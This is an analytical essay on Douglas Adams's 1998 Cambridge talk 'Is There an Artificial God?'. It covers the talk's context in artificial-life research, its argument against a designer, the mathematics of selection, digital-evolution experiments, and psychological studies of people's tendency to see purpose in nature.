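# Douglas Adams's 1998 talk "Is There an Artificial God?"

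## The conference, the talk and its text

"Is There an Artificial God?" is a talk that the English novelist Douglas Adams gave, without a script, to a conference of artificial-life researchers in Cambridge on 11 September 1998. He argued that life needs no designer, and that people came to believe in one because they make tools and so expect the world to have a maker (Adams, 1998). He called himself an "out-and-out atheist", but he also said that invented beings can serve a real purpose, and so "though there isn't an actual god there is an artificial god".

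Adams was 46 and famous for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science-fiction story told in a radio series, novels, a television series and a computer game. The organisers of the Digital Biota 2 conference introduced him as a founding partner and "Chief Fantasist" of The Digital Village, a new-media company whose first big project, the computer game *Starship Titanic*, had come out that April. He was not a scientist. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2001) recalled in his eulogy for his friend, *Douglas Adams (1952-2001)*, that Adams once asked him about going back to university to study zoology. Dawkins advised against it because Adams already knew plenty of science.

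### Artificial life, Tierra and Creatures

Artificial life is the study of life through systems people build, such as programs that copy themselves, vary and compete. The field took shape after a workshop that Christopher Langton organised in September 1987, as Dorin and Stepney (2024) recount in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* Langton complained that ordinary biology has only one example of life to work from. All known life shares a carbon chemistry and a common descent, so nobody can tell which of its features every living thing must have and which are accidents of the Earth's history. Since alien life was unlikely to be found soon, Langton proposed in *Artificial Life* to build more examples.

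Biologists usually take organisms apart to see how they work. Langton wanted to build systems that behave like organisms, using many simple parts that all act at once and respond only to their neighbours. He hoped for emergence, in which many simple interactions produce a pattern that nobody put in directly. Adams had absorbed this way of thinking, and he jokes in his talk that if you take a cat apart to see how it works, the first thing you have is "a non-working cat".

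Adams named two programs as examples of what simple code can produce. The older was Tierra, by the biologist Tom Ray. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer, running inside a real one, with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray put a single digital organism into it, a program that lives in a simulated world and can pass on altered copies of itself. This ancestor, 80 instructions long, searched the memory for the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a free block of that size and copied itself across one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own share of processor time and did the same.

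Ray made the copying slightly unreliable, so that about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Once the programs filled about 80% of the memory, a routine called the "reaper" began to delete them. New programs joined the bottom of its queue, and it deleted the one at the top. A program that kept making errors moved up faster. Processor time was the equivalent of energy for animals and plants, and memory was the equivalent of living space. Ray set no target and gave no scores. Programs that left more copies became common, and parasites soon appeared among them. These were shorter programs that could reproduce only by running a neighbour's copying code.

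Ray said his intent was to "synthesize rather than simulate" life. He counted a system as living if it replicates itself and can evolve without a preset limit, but he conceded that people were unlikely to agree on any such definition. Adams began his talk with a similar point.

The other program, Creatures, was a computer game whose chief architect was Steve Grand. In *Creatures*, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) described virtual pets with a brain of roughly 1,000 simulated neurons and 5,000 connections, a simulated chemistry of energy and hormones, and genes that specified both. When two animals bred, their genes recombined and sometimes mutated. A player could reward an animal by stroking it, punish it with a slap, and teach it a simple language of verbs and objects. Evolution in both programs started from an organism that somebody had built, since Grand's team designed the brain of the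 first generation themselves and Ray wrote the ancestor in Tierra by hand.

In the month after the conference, Times Higher Education put the game's sales at 600,000 copies. Grand's company, CyberLife, aimed to build a machine with human-level intelligence by 2020. In a testimonial on the front of the British box, reproduced in MobyGames' *Creatures*, Adams called the results "awe-inspiring". Jenkins (1998), in *From Creatures to Androids*, quoted him calling the game "more exciting than the discovery of life on Mars". CyberLife sponsored the conference, so Adams had endorsed the sponsor's product before he gave his talk.

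In November 1997 a film-maker working for CyberLife had also interviewed him about artificial life at his London home. Hutton (2012) relayed the film-maker's recollection that the company's evolutionary, bottom-up approach had impressed Adams. *Douglas Adams shares his views on artificial life in rare interview video* (The Verge, 2012) summarised the 27 minutes of footage. Adams talked about how people make tools, find out where they fail and then perfect them, and near the end he discussed banks and the algorithms they use. He was thus already thinking about toolmaking and human institutions ten months before Cambridge, where he used toolmaking to explain why people believe in gods, and used the example of money to defend useful fictions.

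Adams said almost nothing in the talk about whether machines could have minds, but in the filmed interview he predicted that the solution to consciousness would be "a computational answer", so his silence in Cambridge was not due to scepticism. Langton was more guarded on the related question of life. He wrote that if computers ever came alive, this would show only that people can organise computers in such a way that they live, not that life "is" a computation.

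The hopes of 1998 have mostly not been realized. By 2012 CyberLife no longer existed, and the film-maker was still waiting for the artificial-life revolution. Stepney (2025), in *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, set out what a program would need to count as alive and found that none yet meets every requirement, although researchers have built many of the separate mechanisms and, arguably, some partly living systems.

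### Four days at Magdalene College

The conference was the second of its kind. The first met in the Canadian Rockies in 1997, and its theme was the Burgess Shale, a famous bed of fossils from the early history of animals. The announcement for Digital Biota 2 (1998) was showy and looked to the future, promising experts who would discuss how to fuse biology with machines and create a "radically new kind of life on this planet". Digital Biota 2's *Preliminary Call for Participation* (1998) was more sober. The organisers wanted work on whole artificial animals whose behaviour emerges from simulated neurons, chemicals and genes, not from rules that a programmer wrote for each situation. They also invited discussion of philosophical, social and ethical questions.

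The meeting ran from 10 to 13 September 1998 at Magdalene College, just across the river from CyberLife's offices. According to the programme of Digital Biota 2, Dawkins gave the opening keynote on Thursday evening and Langton summed up on Sunday. On Saturday Aaron Sloman, a professor of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, asked what sorts of brains can support what sorts of minds. The philosopher and psychologist Margaret Boden spoke the same day on the social implications of artificial life. In her abstract she mentioned that the field might interact with "the religious impulse" in conflicting ways, so a talk about gods was closer to the conference's subject than it may seem.

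Adams had the slot after dinner on Friday, at 20:30. The programme lists it only as "Debate". He told the audience that he had asked for a debate because he was nervous. He had doubted that he would have time to prepare, and had wondered what an amateur could tell them. After two days of listening, he had so many ideas that he decided to debate himself.

Much of the first half responds to what Adams had heard that day, especially from Larry Yaeger, a scientist at Apple and the creator of PolyWorld, a simulated world in which neural networks evolve. Yaeger had spoken at 13:30, just before Ray. The slides in *The Evolution of Life and Mind* (Yaeger, 1998) open with the question "What is Life?" and list "Product of creation" as the first possible answer. Adams took up this question. He also took up Yaeger's remark about handwriting recognition and his discussion of tautology, crediting him for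 both.

Adams may also have drawn on Yaeger, who, according to DigitalSpace's report on the 1997 meeting, *Artificial Evolution I*, described life as a condition that people attribute to systems with very complex behaviour. Adams's line "Without a god, life is only a matter of opinion" expresses a similar view in a funnier and more provocative way. He was probably alluding to Grand as well. Grand had opened the day with a talk called "Where Newton went wrong", and when Adams came to Newton's "clockwork" picture of the universe, he twice assured his listeners that he meant no disparagement.

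### From tape to print

The talk survives because somebody happened to tape it, for which Dawkins, who was there, thanked goodness in his eulogy for Adams. A recording later circulated online; Boing Boing's *Douglas Adams lecture* linked to it and warned that the sound quality was terrible. The archive of St John's College, Cambridge, holds *Is There an Artificial God?* (1998) as a 16-page typescript with handwritten annotations, which its catalogue describes as the transcript of an extemporised lecture. Biota.org, one of the bodies behind the conference, published a transcript supplied by Grand on the web.

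Adams died in May 2001. At his memorial service that September, Dawkins read out several passages from the speech and said that it "certainly ought to be published somewhere". It appeared in *The Salmon of Doubt*, a collection of Adams's writings published in May 2002. The blog post *Anything that happens happens* (2010) places it at page 126 of the paperback.

Although the talk was extempore, Adams had used some of its material before. Dawkins had heard him perform its most famous passage, about a puddle that admires the hole it lies in, more than once. The sentence about tautology had already appeared at the front of one of Adams's novels. He had polished some of the pieces for years and improvised the connections between them, where the argument is loosest.

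The versions differ slightly, and two of the differences affect the meaning. In the Biota.org transcript, Adams says that "a tautology is something that if it means nothing", no information has gone into it and no consequences have come out. The syntax is broken, but the "if" leaves room for a tautology that does mean something, and he then presents one. Adams's *is there an artificial god?*, a copy with American spelling that seems to follow the book, omits the "if", so a tautology "means nothing" and Adams appears to contradict himself a sentence later.

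In the other case, two commas change the meaning. In the web version, living things "are, so far, beyond the purview" of science, which suggests that science may yet catch up. Without the commas, as in the American copy, they are far beyond it. The web reading suits a talk about how computers are closing the gap. Both versions are a transcriber's or an editor's guess at how Adams paused, so no criticism of him should be based on either.

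### The argument in outline

Put in logical order, Adams's case has five steps. He did not number them, and he presented them out of order, with a long digression on what he called the four ages of sand: the telescope, the microscope, the silicon chip and the optical fibre.

1. Nobody can say exactly where life begins. To decide whether a scrawl is an A or a B, a reader asks what the writer intended. If no creator intended anything by living things, the boundary depends on whichever definition a person chooses.
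2. Complexity comes from below. "Anything that happens, happens" is a tautology, a statement true by its form alone, yet Adams thought that everything else, evolution included, follows from it. Computers let people watch simple steps add up to complicated results. This is a bottom-up explanation: it accounts for something complex by simpler things and processes, without a designer above it. A designer would in turn need explaining, and the result would be "gods all the way up".
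3. People imagined a maker because they are makers. An early toolmaker finds that the world suits him, asks who made it and what for, and concludes that somebody made it for him. The puddle makes the same mistake about its hole.
4. Invented things can do real work. Money is a fiction in Adams's sense, an entity that exists only because people act as if it did, and that has real effects while they do. He put the temple calendar of Balinese rice farmers and the imaginary dragons of feng shui in the same class.
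5. The place that people once gave to a creator is therefore not vacant. A shared fiction fills it and shapes what they do. Before they discard such a fiction, they should find out what it was good for and keep the essential parts.

The title is a pun on "artificial life" that this audience was likely to catch. Langton had defined artificial life as life "made by Man rather than by Nature", so "artificial" refers to its origin and does not mean "fake". Ray insisted that he was making life, not imitating it. Adams drew the comparison himself at the end of the talk, when he called the unexpected properties that emerge in digital life "a precise parallel" to the entities people create around themselves to live and work together.

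A reader can accept some of the five steps and reject others. A religious believer could agree with everything Adams says about money and rice and still hold that a creator exists, while an atheist could accept his account of evolution but think he is far too generous about temple calendars. The story of the toolmaker, even if true, explains why people might believe in a maker whether or not there is one, so the conclusion that "there isn't an actual god" depends mostly on the claim that complexity can build itself from the bottom up.

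## Life and evolution without a designer

### Handwriting and the boundary of life

Adams starts with the word "life", telling the conference that people know a living thing when they see one but find life very hard to define. He had once looked online for a definition and found a great variety, all worded in detail to include some things and exclude others. He compared this with reading handwriting, where the writer's intention settles whether a scrawl is an A or a B. The letter cannot be half of each, because nobody could spell "apple" with it. A fruit fly or a coral reef has no author whose intention could settle whether it is alive, so Adams called the boundary of life "only a matter of opinion".

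The conclusion does not follow. Gold has no author either, yet its boundary is not arbitrary. It is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, and a lump of iron pyrites is not gold even if its owner thinks it is. People traded and tested gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons, and they could already be wrong about a particular lump. Letters need a writer's intention because they are signs, shapes that people use to mean something. Living things are not signs, so even without an author they may still share some structure that distinguishes them from everything else.

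Gold is an easy case because protons come in whole numbers. Life may be more like baldness, which has no sharp boundary. Even so, a cat is alive and a brick is not, and people disagree mainly about things like viruses, digital organisms and the planet as a whole. Adams has a point about those cases, since somebody may have to choose whether to count them as alive.

There can still be reasons for choosing where to draw the line between life and non-life. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues watched simulated worlds change abruptly once self-copying programs appeared, and they proposed using that change to separate "pre-life" from "life". A biologist who thinks metabolism matters more would draw the line elsewhere, and a sterile mule is alive although it will never reproduce. Evidence is relevant to these disagreements about which differences in nature matter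 most.

### The tautology and what selection needs

A man once told Adams that the theory of evolution rests on a tautology, "that which survives, survives", and therefore means nothing. Adams was stumped, but he eventually accepted the charge and treated the tautology as a strength. He reduced the idea to three clauses. The first is "Anything that happens, happens." The second is that if one event causes another, then it causes another. The third is "Anything that, in happening, causes itself to happen again, happens again."

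In *Mostly Harmless*, Adams had followed these three lines with a fourth, a warning that things do not necessarily happen again in chronological order. In Cambridge he left out this joke. He said the two longer lines were unnecessary because they follow from "anything that happens, happens", which was arguably "the prime cause of everything in the Universe".

Strictly speaking, Adams was right that his other statements follow from "Anything that happens, happens", but only because a tautology follows from any statement. Evolution depends on the fact that some things do cause themselves to happen again. "Anything that happens, happens" is true even of a world that contains only a rock, or one of gas in which atoms collide for ever and nothing copies itself. Since it is true of every possible world, it cannot explain why this one has animals. Adams said that no information goes into his tautology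 and an infinite amount comes out, but the information comes from facts about copying that he left unstated.

Natural selection needs three such facts: individuals differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Any of the three can fail. Ray saw inheritance break down in two of his Tierra runs. The programs grew roughly ten times longer while the rate of copying errors stayed the same, until hardly any program could produce an accurate copy, and both populations died out.

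A short calculation shows how selection works when all three conditions hold. Suppose a large population contains two types that breed true. The variant makes up a share p of the population and its members leave w1 offspring each on average, while members of the rival type leave w2. The variant's share in the next generation is

p' = p·w1 / (mean w), where mean w = p·w1 + (1 − p)·w2.

If the variant starts at 1% of the population and leaves 1.1 offspring to its rival's 1.0, the mean is 1.001 and the variant's share rises to 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or about 1.1%. This new share is the p for the next generation, and the ratio of variant to rival grows by 10% every generation. The variant makes up about 54% of the population after 50 generations and more than 99% after 100. If both types leave the same number of offspring, w1 equals the mean and p stays constant.

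The formula is only arithmetic and holds for any two types that breed true. But the values 1.1 and 1.0 depend on things like the thickness of a coat and the coldness of a winter (Adams's own example of adaptation), so a biologist has to measure them.

The complaint that had stumped Adams is an old one, and philosophers have a better answer to it than his. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, critics object that biologists define the "fittest" as those that leave the most offspring, which reduces "survival of the fittest" to the claim that those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Some biologists did define it that way. In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty gave what became the standard reply. They treated fitness as a propensity, meaning an organism's tendency to leave a certain number of offspring because of its build and surroundings. An animal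 can therefore be fit and still die young in a rockfall, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

On this view the fitter type can lose. If the variant in the example starts as a single individual, and each member's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, its line has only about an 18% chance of lasting. So "the fitter type leaves more offspring" is a claim about what will probably happen, and it explains the result rather than just restating it.

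The propensity view has its own difficulties, because no simple average captures the tendency. Suppose one organism leaves two offspring every year, and another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but over two years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if biologists have to work out a new formula for every case, the suspicion of emptiness returns. One proposal avoids this by defining fitness as the long-run growth rate of an organism's descendants, averaged over all their possible futures. Whichever formula is best, Adams conceded too much when he agreed that evolution is a tautology, because it depends on claims that could have been false: animals vary, they inherit coats from their parents, and thick coats help in the cold.

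### Four ages of sand and two detectives

Adams thought that computers had made evolution much easier to believe, and he explained this through a history of things people have made from sand. They first used sand to make glass, and then glass to make lenses for telescopes and microscopes. Telescopes showed that the Earth is a speck in an enormous, mostly empty universe. (Adams said that Copernicus had a telescope, but Copernicus died more than sixty years before it was invented.) Microscopes began the study of the very small, which showed that solid matter is also mostly empty. Both instruments helped people find general laws, but these laws were little help in understanding a cat. Later, people used sand to make silicon chips, and with computers they could watch a process run.

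Adams promised four ages but described only three, so an audience member asked about the fourth. That age has no bearing on evolution. It was the internet, which runs on optical fibre and lets many people communicate with many others. Adams illustrated it with a networked drinks machine at Carnegie Mellon University, from which a stranger 5,000 miles away could release a can that somebody else had paid for.

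Computer programs and evolution share a feedback loop in which, as Adams put it, "the output stage of one generation becomes the input stage of the next". The selection formula works the same way, and the repetition makes its results hard to guess. Few people would predict from a rise of a tenth of a percentage point that the variant would be in the majority 50 generations later, but a computer can do the repetition in an instant.

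Adams was less careful with his examples. He said that simple lines of code can produce enormously complex phenomena, and that this was as true of a word processor as of Tierra or Creatures. But a word processor is complex because programmers planned it. It shows that complicated things can consist of simple steps, which a believer in a designer has no reason to deny, whereas Adams needed examples of complexity that nobody had planned.

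Adams used a story about two detectives to explain what computers had changed. Two equally reliable witnesses see a suspect on the same Tuesday, one in London and the other in Santa Fe. A nineteenth-century detective can only explain this by magic. A twentieth-century detective assumes the man took a plane, and though he may never find out which flight it was, he sees no essential mystery. In the same way, Adams said, people may never know what steps life took on the early Earth, "but it's not a mystery".

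Adams's story works because the modern detective already knows that planes exist, cross the Atlantic and are fast enough. Biologists know even more about how existing species evolved, because fossils and genomes record many of the actual routes. The origin of life is harder to explain, and researchers still disagree about whether life began with molecules that copied themselves, networks of reactions that harnessed energy, or both together. A computer model can show that complexity sometimes arises from simple beginnings, but showing how life on Earth arose requires finding a possible chemical route and evidence that life took that route.

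### What digital evolution has produced

Tierra was the best evidence Adams had in 1998. The 80-instruction ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. Ray traced the first parasite to one flipped bit, which changed 1100 to 1110. The program then located its end at the start of its copying routine, measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The offspring had no copying routine, so to reproduce they had to find and use a complete program's routine nearby in memory, usually within 200 to 400 instructions.

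An arms race followed. Programs of 79 instructions appeared that resisted the 45-instruction parasites, and later a 51-instruction parasite overcame this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then appeared. When a parasite borrowed their code, they took over its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Ray also tested how parasites affect diversity. He put 20 sizes of self-copying program into a world without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 survived, including the parasite.

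Tierra does support Adams on one point, because it shows that copying, error and competition can produce intricate relationships that the programmer did not plan. The programs themselves, however, often became simpler. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Tierra also does not show how copying began. Ray described his method as "engineering over the early history of life". Random changes nearly always break programs in ordinary machine code, so he designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate them better.

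The experiment that comes closest to what Adams wanted took place after his death. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. They used a version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and cut it in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the system itself never copied or scored them. Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds.

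Luck at the start could not explain this, since only three of 1,000 runs produced a takeover in the first 128 rounds. Random mutations weren't necessary either, since about half the runs still produced a takeover without them. The team concluded that copying arose mostly because programs kept rewriting each other.

Self-copying programs did not arise in every language the team tried. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest one they managed to write took 60 bytes. They devised a variant in which 25 bytes were enough. In both languages, a self-copying program planted by hand often took over the soup, but none appeared in billions of executions when the soup started from random code. "Anything that happens, happens" was true in these soups too, but nothing evolved. Much depends on the rules of the world and especially, the team suspected, on how short a self-copying program can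 be.

Some of the same researchers have since revised the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a self-copying program as soon as it appears, whether or not it spreads. In the soup, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 29 million when the researchers drew bytes at random. But when they drew instructions half the time and other bytes the rest, the average fell to 450,000, and one further adjustment brought it down to 94,000. So self-copiers need interaction between programs to spread, but interaction is not an especially good way of finding them. These results make the first step look less impressive, and also easier given the right mixture of bytes, though here the researchers chose the mixture.

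A second follow-up tested whether programs that start as noise can come to do anything besides copy themselves. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes for the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided them into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of being allowed to interact from 30% to 100%, but the program still had to copy itself. The first successful self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later ones copied themselves with a few bytes and had room left for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems rose again. Groups working on a hard problem in isolation consistently failed, but they succeeded when their programs occasionally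 mixed with programs from groups that had easier problems and could build on the simpler solutions.

These results give Adams's position much firmer support than he had in 1998, because the replicators arose without a hand-written ancestor. They still depend on a programmer, though. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the soup in *Computational Life* runs on a fixed interpreter, the software that defines what each instruction does. Chemistry had that role on the early Earth, and only chemists can find out whether its rules were more like those of the soups that produced replicators or those of SUBLEQ.

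Near the end of his talk, Adams also predicted that people working on digital life would see "more and more unexpected properties begin to emerge". The prediction has held up well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of such surprises. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He paused the system at every mutation, tested the mutant on its own and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test's unchanging inputs and respond by not copying themselves at all, so they passed the test and sped up again afterwards. When Ofria made the inputs random, organisms evolved that did the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, and enough of them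 still passed the test.

The 32 stories came from 90 that researchers had sent in because they were surprising, so they cannot show how common surprises are. Surprise also depends on what the experimenter expected. Ofria's case is still a good example for Adams, because the behaviour went directly against what the designer intended.

### Gods all the way up

If complexity can arise from simpler beginnings, a designer is not needed to explain living things. Adams wanted to show that a designer is also a bad explanation. His line about "gods all the way up" adapts the old joke about a world resting on turtles all the way down. The argument depends on the assumption that whatever a designer makes must be a level simpler than the designer. Anyone who explains the world's complexity by a god must then explain a still more complex god.

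Dawkins developed the argument in *The God Delusion* (2006), which he dedicated to Adams's memory. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had compared the chance origin of life to a hurricane assembling a Boeing 747 in a scrapyard. Dawkins replied that a god able to design living things would be the "ultimate Boeing 747", at least as improbable as anything he was supposed to explain. This argument is stronger than Adams's because it does not depend on an endless series of gods. Positing even one god assumes more of what needed explaining. Dawkins also drew a more cautious conclusion, that God almost certainly does not exist.

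The philosopher Alvin Plantinga answered in a 2007 review that an explanation can be good even if nobody can explain the thing it appeals to. Astronauts who found what looked like tractors on a distant planet would rightly infer that somebody had built them, even without knowing where the builders came from. This answers the simple question "Who made the maker?" It is less effective against Dawkins, who wanted to know how any organised complexity comes to exist at all, since the tractors' builders would also be organised and complex.

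Theists have therefore usually denied that God is complex. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that God has no parts, and Plantinga pointed out that on Dawkins's own definition a thing is complex only if it has parts arranged in a way unlikely to come about by chance. Dawkins found it incredible that a being who could plan every organism and hear every prayer might be simple. His doubt has some weight because every mind that anyone has studied depends on an intricate brain, but a theist will say that God is not that kind of mind. The central disagreement is whether knowing a great many things is itself a form of complexity.

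Adams's argument is weaker here than Dawkins's, because his premise that a design is always simpler than its designer fits badly with what he had just argued, that a few simple rules can produce enormously complex results. If so, a creator who chose the rules would not need to be as complex as the results.

Another traditional reply, which Leibniz gave, is that God exists necessarily. Asking what caused such a being would be like asking what caused seven to be prime, and its existence would not be improbable. But this reply needs a separate argument that a necessary being exists and that it is a god. David Hume doubted that anything could exist necessarily, and a character in his *Dialogues* asks why, if something must exist, it could not be the material universe.

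The bottom-up account also needs a starting point. Adams said that it "needs no other explanation whatsoever" because it rests on a tautology, but the tautology cannot explain the existence of matter, the laws of physics or a chemistry in which molecules copy themselves. His starting point is still modest, and biologists have abundant independent evidence for evolution. These are good reasons to prefer evolution to a designer of each species, but much weaker reasons to reject a creator of the laws themselves. Many believers who accept evolution credit God with those laws, and the modern fine-tuning argument also starts from them.

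## Why people think the world was made for them

Adams used a story about an early human to explain why so many people have believed that life has a designer, even if it doesn't need one. When animals move somewhere colder, natural selection takes generations to give them thicker coats, but a human can take a thick coat from another animal. Adams thought that creatures who change their surroundings on purpose would come to believe the world was also made that way.

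After a happy day of making tools, this early man looks around him. The mountains have caves where he can hide from the rain and the bears, the forest is full of nuts and berries, and his cousin has just caught a mammoth. He wonders who made it all. The only makers he knows are people like himself, so he imagines a much bigger, invisible one, probably male. People make things to use them, so he asks what the world is for. It suits him so well that he concludes its maker made it for him.

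Adams called the man's first question, "Who made this?", "totally meaningless and fallacious", which is too strong. The question has a clear meaning, and if the man asked it about a fish trap he would get a correct answer. The man's mistake is assuming that somebody must have made the world.

Archaeologists can confirm that early humans made tools. The rest of Adams's story depends on the psychological claims that people tend to see purposes in nature, infer a maker, model the maker on themselves and put themselves at the centre of the maker's plans. Adams offered no evidence for these claims, but psychologists have tested all four, mostly since his talk.

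### Experiments on seeing purpose in nature

The best-known experiments are by the developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), she showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 university students pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects such as a pointy rock, and offered two explanations of each feature. The rocks might be pointy because bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, or so that animals could scratch themselves when they got itchy. For some participants, the purpose was instead to stop animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them. For the rock, a pond, a sand dune and a stone, first-graders chose the purpose 71% of the time, second-graders 75%, fourth-graders 57% and adults 11%.

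Kelemen wondered whether the children had treated the task as a game of make-believe. She repeated it with new children, but first explained how scientists think clouds form and asked them to think like scientists. Only the fourth-graders became less inclined to choose purposes. Each age group had only 16 participants, and random guessing would have produced 50%, so the fourth-graders' result is weak evidence of a preference. The difference between the younger children and the adults is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

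In a review article, Kelemen (1999) suggested that the tendency probably comes from children's early understanding of intentions and of man-made objects. Children constantly see people use things, and they may conclude that rivers contain water so that people can swim, just as cups have handles so that people can drink. This is close to Adams's idea, but his early man asks who made the world before he asks what it is for, while a child may see the purpose first and have only a vague idea of a maker, or none.

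Parents do not seem to teach this way of thinking directly. In *Why things happen*, Kelemen and Casler reported on interviews with mothers of Mexican descent about their preschool children's questions. Most of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose, and the parents generally answered with a cause. Upbringing still matters, since secular Jewish children in Israel are much less likely than Orthodox ones to think that kinds of animals and people exist for a purpose.

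Most adults reject such explanations when they have time to think, so researchers have tested them under time pressure. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked scientists (physicists, chemists and geologists), students and humanities professors to judge whether explanations were true or false. When hurried, all three groups accepted more false statements about purposes in nature. Their answers to control questions did not worsen as much, so haste alone cannot explain the result.

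These participants had all grown up in a culture with a long Christian tradition, so Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, ran the test on 105 students in Beijing. On average, the students rated their belief in gods at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged 100 sentences, including "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Students who had at most 5.3 seconds per sentence accepted 14% more of the false purposes than those with unlimited time, but made only 6% more errors on the control sentences. That difference was barely statistically significant. The Chinese students also accepted far fewer false purposes than Western students had, which suggests that culture affects how often people express the tendency even if it doesn't create it.

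Other teams have found the effect of time pressure in Ireland, and *Means to an end*, a more recent study of moral judgement, found it too. Rottman and colleagues mentioned an unpublished attempt that failed to find it. On balance, the evidence supports a widespread tendency to see purposes in nature, though a few seconds' thought or some education in science can weaken it.

Researchers also disagree about what the tendency is. Ojalehto, Waxman and Medin (2013), in *Teleological reasoning about nature*, pointed out that infants distinguish natural things from man-made ones, so it would be strange if schoolchildren confused them. They also asked how indigenous peoples without Western schooling could have such expert knowledge of ecology if they reasoned about nature so badly. They suggest that somebody who says earthworms tunnel "in order to aerate the soil" may be describing how worms and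 soil depend on each other, without thinking of a design. The results from Beijing count somewhat against this, because Chinese adults tend to pay more attention to relationships than Americans do, yet the students accepted fewer explanations based on purpose.

### From a purpose to a maker

Seeing purpose in nature does not automatically lead to belief in a god. The Beijing students' belief in gods had almost no correlation with their acceptance of false purposes. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* reviews a study of Alzheimer's patients, who strongly preferred purpose-based explanations but were not especially likely to believe in a divine designer.

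In 2015 Elisa Järnefelt, Caitlin Canfield and Kelemen tested Adams's question more directly. They showed people photographs of natural things and asked whether some being had made them on purpose. Non-religious adults in North America and Finland said yes more often when they had to answer quickly. So the idea of a maker may occur even to people who reject it. But the studies do not show that the idea originally came from making tools, and everyone in them had heard of a creator.

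Next, the man pictures a larger version of himself. The Greek poet Xenophanes described the same tendency about 2,500 years ago, remarking that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. The idea also has some experimental support. In a 1996 study, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil had people read stories about God and then recall them. Many participants who said that God can attend to everything at once still remembered him finishing one task before starting another.

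Preston and Shin (2020), in *Anthropocentric biases in teleological thinking*, tested the last step, "for us". Half of their 137 online participants judged statements such as "Trees make oxygen so that people can breathe". The other half read the same statements about something else, such as leopards. People accepted 45% of the statements about humans and the Earth, but only 20% of the others. In a second study with 303 people, the figures were 59% and 33%, and time pressure made no difference. (The pressure was mild, because the hurried group still took about eight seconds per question.)

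Part of the gap may be due to wording. "So that leopards can breathe" sounds as if trees exist for leopards in particular, which is odd even to somebody who thinks trees have a purpose. Part of it comes from what people know. When Preston and Shin described how the ozone layer protects giraffes, the difference between "to protect humans" and "to protect giraffes" shrank from 1.5 points to 0.5 on a seven-point scale. Religious people accepted more of the design statements overall, but in the first two studies they favoured humans no more than other people did. This step in Adams's story has more direct support than any other.

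Adams's story is less convincing as history. In 2016 the anthropologists Hervey Peoples, Pavel Duda and Frank Marlowe used the family tree of 33 hunter-gatherer societies to estimate which religious beliefs are oldest. The oldest was animism, the belief that animals, plants and places have spirits. Creator gods who take an interest in human affairs seem to have come later. If this is right, the first toolmakers saw many spirits in the mountain and the stream, and people only later came to believe that a single maker had created them all.

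### The puddle

Adams compared early man to a puddle that wakes up one morning, notices how well its hole fits it, and decides that the hole "must have been made to have me in it". The puddle shrinks in the sun but, until it disappears, keeps believing that all will be well.

The match between a puddle and its hole is not evidence that anyone planned it, because water takes the shape of whatever holds it. Natural selection similarly shapes living things to fit their habitats, but it works far more slowly and through the deaths of those that fit badly.

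Adams also wanted to warn people about complacency. Straight after the puddle story, he talked about the death of the Sun and the computer failures expected on 1 January 2000, which he said everybody had had plenty of warning about. His warning applies even if the world was made for us, since a house designed for its owner can still burn down. People can also be complacent for reasons unrelated to religion, as they were when they put off fixing old software.

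### Fine-tuning

Many people now use the puddle against the fine-tuning argument, which Adams did not mention. Physicists have found that small changes in many physical constants would leave a universe without the complexity life needs. With a slightly weaker strong nuclear force, for example, there would be no periodic table. This is called fine-tuning, though the term does not imply a tuner. Some believers take fine-tuning as evidence of a creator, and some atheists reply that these believers are reasoning like the puddle.

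The astrophysicists Geraint Lewis and Luke Barnes think this reply fails. They are fans of Adams and agree that people should consider the process that made them before they marvel at their surroundings. But in *The trouble with "puddle thinking"* (2021), they argue that "Any hole will do for a puddle", while most universes could not support life. In a universe that collapses after one second, for example, nothing has time to adapt.

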